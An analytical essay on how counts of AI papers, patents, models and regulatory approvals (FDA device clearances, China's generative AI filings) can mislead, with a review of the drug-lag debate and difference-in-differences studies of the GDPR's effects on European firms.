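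It is unclear whether more AI knowledge flows from the United States to China or the other way. Stanford HAI writes that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI inventors rely on American patents much more heavily than Americans rely on Chinese ones. Differences in the length of reference lists may explain the contradiction, because Fang and colleagues compare how intensively each side cites the other, not only how often. Their result deserves more weight because they designed their study to answer this question.

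### Subsidies and software

Chinese local governments have paid people to patent. Mondaq's *Ending Patent Subsidies in China* explains that a subsidy could exceed the filing fee, so people could profit from applying to patent worthless inventions, and that a small industry of agencies grew up to file the applications. Officials also had targets to meet. Guan's *Coordinated Patents* (2025) warns that state-led patenting can produce thickets of overlapping patents that block other inventors, and can weaken the market signals that normally show which inventions are worth protecting.

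China's government came to a similar view. In January 2021 the national patent office, CNIPA, announced a shift from quantity to quality. China IP Law Update reported that subsidies for applications were to end by 30 June that year and subsidies for grants by 2025. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reported that local authorities had to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year. The 98,000 AI patents of 2024 therefore date from the last years of the subsidies, and many of the applications for them are older.

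China granted 394,462 invention patents of all kinds in the first half of 2025, almost 29% fewer than a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025). China's patent office, CNIPA, gave no reason for the drop, which could have come from the loss of subsidies or from stricter examination. If AI patents followed the general trend, China's AI patent total for 2025 will fall without any loss of ability in AI.

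Fang and colleagues offer the best evidence that the Chinese patents are not mostly junk. They measured how far a listed company's share price rose on the day it received a patent, after allowing for market-wide movements. In both countries AI patents brought a larger rise than other patents, including when the owner was a Chinese state-owned enterprise. Private Chinese firms were also slightly more likely to cite patents from state-owned enterprises and universities than patents from other private firms. However, the premium compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents, so it cannot show that a Chinese AI patent is worth as much as an American one. It is also weak evidence about the patents of unlisted applicants, for whom a subsidy may have mattered most.

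Europe's low patent total has a legal cause that is much older than the GDPR. The European Patent Convention, the 1973 treaty that created the European Patent Office, excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", so an applicant must show that the software solves a technical problem, such as controlling a turbine. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, so the two systems differ only in degree. Stanford HAI cautions that patent standards vary between countries but does not estimate how much this matters. Denmark's AI patents cluster in energy and wind power, where inventions pass the European test easily, but Denmark's industry would explain the cluster equally well.

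This limit is a rule, and it may well lower Europe's patent count. Relaxing it would produce more European AI patents even if nobody invented anything new, but relaxing the GDPR or the AI Act would not change the limit.

### A different leader for each count

These are the main national figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, with model counts from its revised edition.

| Measure | China | Europe | United States | Leader |
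|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 11.1% | 7.3% | China |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 12.6% | China |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 | no total given | 46 | United States |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 3.0% | 12.1% | China |
| AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | 7.0 | no total given | 4.7 | South Korea (14.3) |
| Forward citations to AI patents granted 2010–24 | 29.8% | 4.2% | 51.9% | United States |
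| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 2 | 59 | United States |

ITIF (2024), a technology think tank in Washington, attributed the American lead in AI partly to "a supportive regulatory environment". Supporters of that view can cite the last two rows. But China, whose government licenses generative AI services before the public may use them, leads the first, second and fourth rows. Europe publishes more AI papers than the US and receives 50% more citations, although the GDPR has applied there since 2018. If strict rules lowered countries' rankings enough to outweigh everything else, China, Europe and the US would not change places so often.

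Europe publishes more papers than the US partly because it has well over one and a half times as many people, and per head the lead disappears. The table also doesn't prove that regulation is harmless, since China and Europe might both publish still more under lighter rules. Licensing applies to products, and the GDPR makes allowances for scientific research, so a supporter of looser rules could fairly answer that papers are the wrong place to look for damage. But that supporter could then no longer use these counts as evidence that regulation causes damage.

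Changes over time do not support the claim much either. Hung finds that the American and EU shares of AI papers have both fallen since 2000, from a combined 57% or more to under 25%. The US share fell without a GDPR. One cause may be commercial success, since a country's share of papers can fall when its companies hire its researchers. Hung cites research showing that the most-cited deep-learning specialists are the most likely to leave universities for technology companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex.

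### What the counts are good for

Papers and patents are better for measuring a country's long-run research capacity than for deciding which country leads this year. Hung argues that papers are a leading indicator because they show where new ideas are emerging and supply the open knowledge that later products depend on. They also reflect the number of trained people in a country, who may go on to found or staff companies. Unlike the model counts, they do not depend on how many versions a few firms choose to release, and a trend over ten or twenty years can still be informative despite errors that would make a comparison between two editions unreliable.

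China's rise is the clearest example. It appears in Hung's split counts, the top 100, both patent counts, and the leading journals studied by Qiu and colleagues, where China's share of computer science articles rose from 2.4% in 2000 to 42.5% in 2021. These measures have different flaws. Patent subsidies, for example, cannot explain why more Chinese authors publish in selective English-language journals, so the rise is real even if some counts exaggerate it.

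The same reading gives supporters of looser rules in Europe a better argument than the one they usually make. Europe is second in papers and nearly level with China in citations, but far behind in models. It evidently has the researchers, so something must be failing between the laboratory and the market, where rules on data and products apply. Shortages of capital, high energy prices and American salaries also affect companies at that point. To separate the effects of these factors, researchers have to compare companies that a rule affected with similar companies that it did not, which national totals do not allow.

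## What counts of approvals measure

A company can release a model or publish a paper without asking anyone, and it can sell an invention without patenting it, but it cannot legally sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows it. The number of approvals is therefore an odd statistic for ranking countries, because it depends on the decisions of the regulator whose strictness is in dispute. Some speakers treat approvals as output, like models or papers, and assume that the country with more of them is ahead. Others treat them as a burden, as President Trump did when he complained that AI companies could need 50 approvals from 50 states.

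The number of approvals in a year is the number of applications the regulator decides, multiplied by the share it approves. The law determines which products need an application. Suppose firms file 100 applications a year at an even pace, each review takes twelve months, and the regulator approves 60%. The count is then 60 a year, and any of four different changes would raise it to 90.

| Change | Applications decided | Share approved | Approvals |
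|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Firms file half as many applications again | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| The regulator lowers its standards | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| The law extends to 50 more products a year | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| Review time falls from twelve months to six | 150, then 100 | 60% | 90, then 60 |

When review speeds up, the regulator finishes the 100 applications left from the year before and also the 50 that arrive between January and June. The number of approvals then drops back to 60, although every approved product reaches buyers six months earlier than before. When the law's scope widens, the number of approvals stays higher but fewer products are on sale, because firms can sell only the 30 newly covered products that the regulator approves. Before the change, they could sell all 50 without permission.

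Strict rules can also do harm by discouraging firms from applying. If expensive tests deter 50 of 100 applicants, approvals fall from 60 to 30 while the approval rate stays at 60%. Measuring that harm requires an estimate of how many products firms would have developed under the old rules. American economists and doctors argued for most of the 1970s about how to make that estimate.

### The drug lag

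From 1938, American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe. The drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market because she thought its maker had not tested it properly. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, to submit their plans before testing it on people, and to wait for the FDA's decision however long it took. According to Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

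*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, counts new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 233 of them in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules after 1962. He found in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. When both countries got a drug at different times, Britain got it first about twice as often as the United States did. This gap became known as the drug lag.

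Having fewer new drugs could be good for patients if the missing ones were useless or dangerous. Wardell therefore reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and concluded that American doctors should generally have had them. He also surveyed British and American doctors, and found that the British thought the drugs important while most of the Americans had not heard of them. He concluded that Britain had gained more from the new drugs than it had lost through side effects. He wanted to release drugs earlier and monitor them more closely afterwards, not to abolish the rules.

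In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to estimate directly how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs had followed growth in demand, measured by figures such as the number of prescriptions, and projected that relationship past 1962. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page critical of the agency, gives his forecast as 41 new drugs a year. Grabowski and colleagues put the actual number at about 17. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He estimated that each year they saved consumers about $100 million on ineffective drugs and cost them $350 million to $450 million in lost drugs, lost information and weaker competition.

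### Was it the law?

The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, replied that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and Germany, and argued that researchers everywhere were running out of easy discoveries. Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, pointed out that thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies independently of the law, and thought they would have become more cautious even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's model cannot rule out either explanation, because it includes only demand and attributes everything it cannot explain to the law.

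Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effect from these other causes. British companies had the same science and the same memory of thalidomide, but the government did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs that companies discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as it did in Britain, the amendments roughly halved it. A fuller statistical model similarly estimated that the law had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. Economists now call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one.

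Britain was an imperfect control. Its government began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963, and its companies also designed drugs for the American market, where the new rules raised their costs. Both facts would make the estimate too low. But Grabowski and colleagues had British figures for only two years before the change, so they could not check whether the two countries had been moving in parallel. Later figures support their reading. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, its index of research productivity fell from 100 in 1966–70 to 42 in 1970–74, while the American index fell only to 74.

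The FDA also said that the count included too many drugs of little value, and that the number of important new ones had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the criteria for importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant fall in their number. Sales data support him, since new drugs' share of all prescription drug sales fell from 20% in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71, a slightly steeper drop than in their number. If the law had kept out only drugs that hardly anyone wanted, their share of sales should have fallen less. But doctors do prescribe bad drugs, so sales are a weak test of medical value.

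The 1962 law probably caused a large part of the fall but not all of it, though Peltzman attributed all of it to the law. Whether the law was a mistake also depends on how much harm the missing drugs would have done. Seidman quotes an economist on a government review panel who thought the available evidence could not show the law's overall effect on consumers.

### A list of names beats a number

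Peltzman's estimate did not persuade Congress. At hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name one significant drug available in Britain but not in America. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson called the study "totally useless".

Wardell could name drugs that Americans lacked. Two of them, practolol and oxprenolol, treated heart disease in some patients who could not tolerate the only similar drug on the American market. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drugs bureau, withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. He called any lag "an inevitable result" of the legal standards, but opposed repealing them. Practolol turned out to be a poor argument for faster approval, because it damaged some patients' eyes and its maker withdrew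 the tablets in the mid-1970s.

By then the FDA had changed its own procedures. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that a single sceptical official had been able to block them. Managers removed this and other bottlenecks, and approvals followed. The law had not changed, so one official's role can greatly affect a count of approvals. Seidman could not establish whether Wardell's evidence, industry pressure or the managers' own opinions had caused the change in procedures.

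Seidman also noticed that a bad drug has identifiable victims, whose families can testify, while nobody knows which patients a delayed drug would have saved. Commissioner Schmidt said that the agency could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. Critics of the law therefore needed a count to draw attention to the patients who had gone without a drug.

### Faster review and its price

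The lag lasted well into the 1980s. *The drug lag*, an update of Wardell's comparison, reports that Britain was first to introduce 114 new drugs from 1977 to 1987, and the United States 41. Britain had 70 drugs that were not available in the United States, which had 54 that were not available in Britain, a much smaller difference than in Wardell's decade.

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying a fee for each application, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines, usually twelve months for an ordinary drug and six for an important one. Review times roughly halved during the 1990s. Approvals of new compounds peaked at 53 in 1996, partly because the FDA was clearing old applications, and fell to 30 two years later. The 1996 peak reflected faster reviews, not a lasting rise in American innovation.

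Researchers disagree about how much harm faster approval did. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. The same year Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access under the 1992 act had been worth more than twice as many years of life as the drugs later withdrawn for safety could have taken. Both can be right, because faster review may be good on balance even if decisions rushed to meet a deadline are worse. More recently *Peltzman Revisited*, an economics paper, estimated that the quick approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, and that easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices enough to outweigh some loss of innovation.

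### The FDA's list of AI devices

The most quoted count of AI approvals is the FDA's list of medical devices that use AI. Most of these devices are programs that help doctors interpret scans. In September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, up from the 1,247 that FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reported in July 2025. The FDA authorised ten such devices in the decade after 1995, and 253 in 2024.

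Of the 1,614 devices, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs, 1,553 (96.2%) came through a route known as 510(k), 40 were new kinds of device of low or moderate risk, and 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest procedure. For a 510(k), the maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and performance to one already legally on sale. The FDA says that it "clears" these devices and uses "approves" only for premarket approval, so only 21 of the devices are FDA-approved in the agency's sense of the word.

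The law leaves much medical AI off the FDA's list. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2016 statute excludes software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records, and some software that advises doctors. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds devices mainly by searching their published summaries for AI-related terms and may miss a device whose summary doesn't mention AI.

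Deregulation could even make the list grow more slowly. The FDA has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from the 510(k) requirement, and radiology is the largest category. Makers of exempt devices could start selling them sooner, but the new products would not be counted as authorisations. A critic of regulation who used the list to measure progress would see a slowdown in the United States after the deregulation they wanted.

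Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, presents the total as evidence that the FDA, "a global leader in healthcare regulation", is adapting to AI. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index cited the rise from six authorisations in 2015 to 223 in 2023 as a sign that AI was entering everyday life. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, uses the count to argue that devices are being cleared faster than evidence for them is gathered. Lunde could link 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and found that only three had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

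This result is less of a concern for software that measures an organ or flags a suspicious image, since a maker can test it on stored scans. Lunde's search would also miss unregistered studies. Even so, the result means that a country with more cleared devices does not necessarily have healthier patients, and that a regulator could match the American figure by accepting the same evidence.

Europe has no equivalent list, so nobody can say how far it trails on this measure. The EU has no single authority that approves devices. Private organisations called notified bodies certify most of them, and makers of the lowest-risk devices certify their own. The FDA's figure covers every device authorised for sale in the United States, whoever made it, so it does not measure American invention. Siemens Healthineers, a German company, is among the firms with the most entries.

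The list also has little to do with the AI in Draghi's count. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess the risks of such devices and monitor them after sale. Supporters of faster review could fairly call that a delay, and the 1,614 authorisations are not evidence against that claim.

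### China's register of generative AI

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a compulsory filing with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to its November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on someone else's filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. The notice covers 133 services added in September and October, including three that run on phones and one that imitates human company.

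The count is based on a filing rule that took effect in August 2023 with China's Interim Measures for generative AI. A provider must file if its service could influence public opinion or help people to organise, which covers most chatbots open to the public. Companies that use a model only internally do not have to file. A provider first submits its documents to the regulator's provincial office. Technical requirements issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 oblige it to check its training data for illegal content and test the model on at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers include ones that threaten state power or offend against "core socialist values". Once the service is running, the provider must display the model's name and filing number.

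Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" system, because the provider must also file its algorithm with the central regulator. In practice the procedure works like a licence, although the Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. A provider cannot open the service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. Cui and Fan's guide for companies, *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, devotes a whole part to the legal liability of those that fail to file.

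The total has grown quickly.

| Date | Generative AI services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| August 2025 | 538 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Chinese officials and state media cite these figures as a sign of speed. Cui (2025), in *China Daily*, described the early figures as a surge, alongside a claim that some Chinese services led the world. Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) listed the total among the "new breakthroughs" of the country's five-year plan. Li (2025), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超五亿人*, summarised an official report that gave the August 2025 figure along with China's 38.58% share of the world's AI patent applications. Cities also compete on this measure. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*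 (2026) reported more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total.

Some of the growth surely reflects a boom in Chinese AI, but the rule and its administrators also contribute. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's officials give companies individual help with their filings and have cut the average time to two months. The filings cover services offered to the public, a much broader category than notable models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings for 2025, about 13 for each of the 35 notable Chinese models in Stanford HAI's revised count for that year.

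The United States has no comparable requirement and therefore no comparable number. It would be absurd for an American politician to claim that the country lags by comparing the 1,245 filings with zero, since American companies release chatbots without filing anything. The filings show that many companies can pass checks before release, but they don't prove that such checks do not hold an industry back, as a supporter of regulation might argue. The regulator's notice lists completed filings but not the number of refusals or withdrawn applications, and nobody knows how many companies never applied.

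## Whether the GDPR slowed European firms

Rankings compare Europe with the United States, but showing that the GDPR slowed European firms requires comparing Europe with what it would have been without the law. Economists can't observe that counterfactual, so they estimate it from firms the law did not cover. Their estimates of the damage range from a 0.1% rise in production costs to the loss of a third of the apps in the Google Play store. Much of this variation comes from how each study built its comparison.

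### Subtracting the older gap

Suppose that in 2020 the average European firm stores 94 units of data and the average American firm 120. The gap of 26 reflects every difference between the two economies, including many that are older than the GDPR. Difference-in-differences, the method that Grabowski and colleagues applied to British and American drugs, removes the older differences by comparing changes instead of levels:

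effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

| Data stored per firm | 2016 | 2018, just before the rule | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| European firms, case A | 80 | 90 | 94 |
| European firms, case B | 86 | 90 | 94 |

The effect is (94 − 90) − (120 − 110) = −6. The gap was 20 units before the rule and 26 after it, and only the increase of six counts as the rule's effect under this method.

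The formula uses only the last two columns, so it gives −6 in both cases. The 2016 column shows that this is wrong for case B. In case A, European and American firms each added ten units before the rule, and European firms added only four after it. In case B, European firms added four units both before and after the rule. The gap was already widening by six units every two years, and the rule had no effect.

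The method therefore depends on an assumption called parallel trends, that the two groups would have moved together without the rule. Researchers test it by checking whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Passing the test makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it, because something else may have affected one group just as the rule took effect.

The GDPR is harder to study this way than most laws because it also binds foreign companies that handle Europeans' data, and many others copied its standards, a spread that the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". In *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper on method, the French data protection authority CNIL warns that the law may have influenced the control group too. If American firms also cut back on data because of the GDPR, a comparison with them makes its effect look too small. CNIL adds that researchers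 can confuse the law with what large private companies did in its name, and that most studies cover online advertising, which depends on personal data far more than the rest of the economy. It considers the effect on GDP impossible to measure so far. The economist Garrett Johnson, whose 2022 review of the field CNIL cites, also wrote of "key challenges for empirical research". CNIL enforces the GDPR in France and has an interest in a mild verdict, but its warnings apply equally to studies that find no harm.

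The measured effect also depends on when researchers measure it. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the evidence by Martin and von Grafenstein, describes a study of outside companies' cookies on European news sites. A visitor received about 87 of these cookies just before the law applied, 32 just after and 58 some months later. A study that stopped counting in June 2018 would therefore have reported a fall of nearly two-thirds instead of a third.

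### Less data in the cloud

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), the study behind Draghi's 20% figure, avoids several of these problems. It uses monthly records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers of how much data each customer stored and how much computing it bought. One of the four researchers works at Microsoft. The researchers kept only firms that used data centres on one side of the Atlantic, since a firm with servers on both sides probably has customers on both and is only partly subject to the law. The storage analysis covers about 16,300 European firms, including British ones, and 16,400 American firms. The data run from July 2015 to March 2020, so the pandemic hardly affects them.

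Their regression does the same subtraction as the formula above, for thousands of firms at once:

log Yᵢₜ = δ₁ × EUᵢ × (first year) + δ₂ × EUᵢ × (second year) + αᵢ + τ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the data that firm i stored in month t, and EUᵢ is 1 for a European firm and 0 for an American one. The term αᵢ accounts for permanent differences between firms, and τ accounts for the growth common to firms in the same industry with similar cloud use before the law. There are 110 such groups, so the model compares a small European software firm with small American software firms. After these adjustments, δ₁ and δ₂ measure the effects in the first and second years after May 2018, and εᵢₜ is the error term.

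European firms stored 12.9% less data than comparable American firms in the first year and 25.7% less in the second, when they also used 15.4% less computing. These figures are differences in logarithms, so 25.7% corresponds to an actual gap of about 23%. The two groups had followed the same trend in the quarters before the law applied, so the gap was not a continuation of an earlier divergence. The result also holds for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which rarely have their own servers to move data to.

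The study compares European firms with American firms that were growing quickly, so the fall in storage it reports doesn't necessarily mean that European firms deleted data. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022. They suggest that the gap may instead come from investment in AI, which uses a great deal of cloud computing. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while European investment stagnated. They also find it suspicious that manufacturers, which hold less personal data, show the largest fall in storage, at 40%, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other services.

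Demirer and colleagues reply that data matters less to manufacturers, which can therefore cut back more easily. An American AI boom would also explain only part of the pattern. If AI work needs more computing per gigabyte than ordinary work does, the boom should have opened a wider gap in computing than in storage, but the storage gap was wider. On the other hand, if the law was the cause, firms in countries with stricter data protection authorities should have cut storage more. Their estimated cut is 6.3 points larger, but with a standard error of 4.8 points, the difference could easily be chance. The GDPR probably slowed the growth of data storage in Europe, but the effect may be well below 26%.

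### How a small cost became 20%

The cloud provider did not charge Europeans 20% more. Its prices moved in the same way on both continents. Demirer and colleagues inferred a hidden cost from how firms changed their mix of computing (C) and data (D). In simplified form, their model is:

C/D = k × [(1 + λ) × price of data ÷ price of computing]^σ

Here λ is the extra cost that the GDPR adds to each unit of data, k is a constant for each firm, and σ measures how readily firms replace data with computing when data becomes more expensive. The estimates of σ are low, between 0.32 and 0.44, because a firm needs data to compute on. If σ is 0.4 and the GDPR raises the cost of data by 20%, the ratio of computing to data rises by a factor of 1.2^0.4, or about 7.6%. The researchers instead inferred the increase in cost from the change in the ratio. Because σ is low, small errors have a large effect on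 the estimated cost. The same 7.6% shift would imply a cost increase of 26% if σ were 0.32 and 18% if it were 0.44.

Martin and von Grafenstein reject the estimate. The GDPR regulates the processing of data, which includes computing, so they see no reason why it should make storage more expensive relative to computing. But this objection also implies that the estimate could be too low, because the method measures only relative costs and would miss part of the cost of a law that made both more expensive. Their stronger objection is that firms mostly complain of legal uncertainty and of things they believe the law forbids, and a model in which data simply costs a little more describes neither.

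Even if the study's estimates are right, the GDPR raised firms' total costs only slightly. Data accounts for 23% of what firms spend on data and computing together, so a 22.4% rise in its cost, the figure in the February 2026 revision, raises that combined spending by only 3.9%. For software firms the increase is 5.3%, and because data and computing make up about 11.8% of their costs, their production costs rise by roughly 0.6%. The rise is 0.16% for other services and 0.08% for manufacturing. Across the EU industries in the study, this comes to about €18 billion a year. Data costs rise by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

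Draghi told his Brussels audience that "research backs this up" and gave a figure of about 20%, but he named no study. His wording matches the earlier abstract by Demirer and colleagues, which puts the increase in the cost of data at 20%. According to the next sentence of that abstract, overall production costs rose by only 0.1–0.5%. Draghi left this out, so a listener could easily have taken 20% for the increase in a company's total costs.

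He also placed the figure directly after a complaint about training AI models on public web data, which the study does not examine. Its data end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. It leaves out multinational companies, the cost of hiring a data protection officer, and any products that firms abandoned, so the true cost could be much higher. It also does not measure the GDPR's benefits for consumers, as Mert Demirer says in Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use*.

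### Apps without a control group

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect in the Google Play store, where it followed 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as steeply, so the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. Using a model of demand, the researchers estimated that consumers would get 32% less value from apps in the long run.

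This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The researchers acknowledge that one is hard to find, because the law applies to any app with European users. In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns argue that the lack of a control group probably makes the number of exits too high. As Martin and von Grafenstein summarise their reasons, Google changed its review process and purged low-quality apps in the same period, Apple's store did not lose apps on a comparable scale, and Europe brought in less than 18% of the Play store's app revenue. A developer in Brazil or Indonesia would be unlikely to delete an app for fear of a European regulator if few Europeans used it.

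The GDPR removed some apps. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019 and found that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey misses developers who had gone out of business, but it covers only Germany and counts developers who withdrew at least one app, not the share of apps withdrawn. It therefore supports the finding that apps were lost, but not that one-third were lost worldwide.

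### Venture capital and new products

Investment may be the main way the GDPR affects AI firms, since a start-up that trains large models spends heavily before it earns anything. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary of this work and two follow-up papers, the EU had 22–25% fewer deals per month after May 2018, relative to the earlier trend and to the United States. The average deal was up to 33.8% smaller. Young and data-intensive companies were affected most, and American investors accounted for the change.

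Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so the study, like the cloud study, describes slower growth rather than a decline. It may also count some money twice. If Europe and America each had 100 deals and investors responded to the GDPR by moving ten from Europe to America, the method would show a fall of about 20%, although Europe had lost only 10% of its deals. The larger figure is a fair measure of how far Europe fell behind America, but it exaggerates what Europe would regain by repealing the law.

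Studies of actual innovation find much less of a slowdown. Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer used surveys of German firms by ZEW, an economic research centre in Mannheim, and found no fall in total innovation up to 2020, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. Firms did change what they worked on. Sales of products new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8%, while sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%. Small and young firms, and those in knowledge-intensive services, drove the shift.

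Blind and his co-authors suggest that the law made firms tidy up their data and so notice ways to improve existing products. This is a version of the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's idea that well-designed rules can prompt innovation that pays back their cost. Martin and von Grafenstein doubt it, because a firm that rebuilds a product to comply with the GDPR can report the result as an innovation even if customers would not pay more for it. Their interpretation also explains why firms that told ZEW the law had hampered them still reported more sales from incremental innovations.

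Surveys of firms give the bleakest picture. In a 2019 ZEW survey, 35% of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, under 5% said it had made it easier, and 40% saw no effect. Every year since 2020, at least 56% of firms surveyed by BitKom, the German digital trade association, have said that a project failed or never started because of the law in the previous twelve months. In 2024, 52% of firms in BitKom's survey said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, compared with 24% in ZEW's. BitKom represents firms that want lighter rules, which may explain some of the difference. Neither survey measures how much was lost, since a firm that dropped a minor marketing tool counts the same as one that dropped its main product.

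Firms' behaviour suggests that the GDPR can impose heavy compliance costs even where enforcement is weak, although CNIL argues that these two criticisms contradict each other. Six years after the GDPR began to apply, nearly 80% of German companies had still not fully implemented it, and about the same share called legal uncertainty a major problem. A company can pay for legal advice and cancel projects out of caution even if the regulator seldom fines anyone.

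The evidence on AI itself is thin and mixed. A study of patents up to 2021 found that EU companies moved slightly towards methods that need less data, and that their total AI patenting fell by 1.1% after 2018. CNIL, citing work by the same lead researchers, says the net effect on AI patents may be indistinguishable from zero. A study of eleven large American financial companies found that those with more European business invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organise their data. That finding is weak evidence about European start-ups, because the companies studied were rich and based in the United States.

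### What the reviewers concluded

Martin and von Grafenstein planned to call their review "Much Ado about Little?" but changed the title after reviewing the evidence. They conclude that the GDPR has a significant negative effect on innovation, but note that most of the effects anyone has quantified are small and that nearly all the data stop around 2021. Small losses could add up to a significant effect, but no study has tracked them for long enough to tell. Medical research may have suffered most, though good statistics are lacking. One Nordic consortium said it had spent "more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities".

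Martin, who studies innovation, and von Grafenstein, a lawyer, disagree about the remedy. Martin would relax the limits on collecting and reusing data. Von Grafenstein thinks the GDPR already allows much of what firms believe it forbids, and blames uncertainty and the cautious habits of German institutions. A Finnish study gives some support to his view and to Draghi's complaint about national additions to the GDPR. It found that research on medical registries did not decline after the GDPR, but did decline after a stricter Finnish law on the reuse of health data.

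*Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) reaches similar conclusions. The report, co-written by the Bocconi University economist Francesco Decarolis with disclosed funding from Amazon, reviews published studies and adds interviews with industry experts. It finds that the GDPR raised formal privacy standards at a significant and uneven cost, and that it slowed venture investment and innovation in industries that depend on data. Firms said in the interviews that their largest lasting expense was working out what the law requires, not buying technology, a finding that studies of cloud use could not capture.

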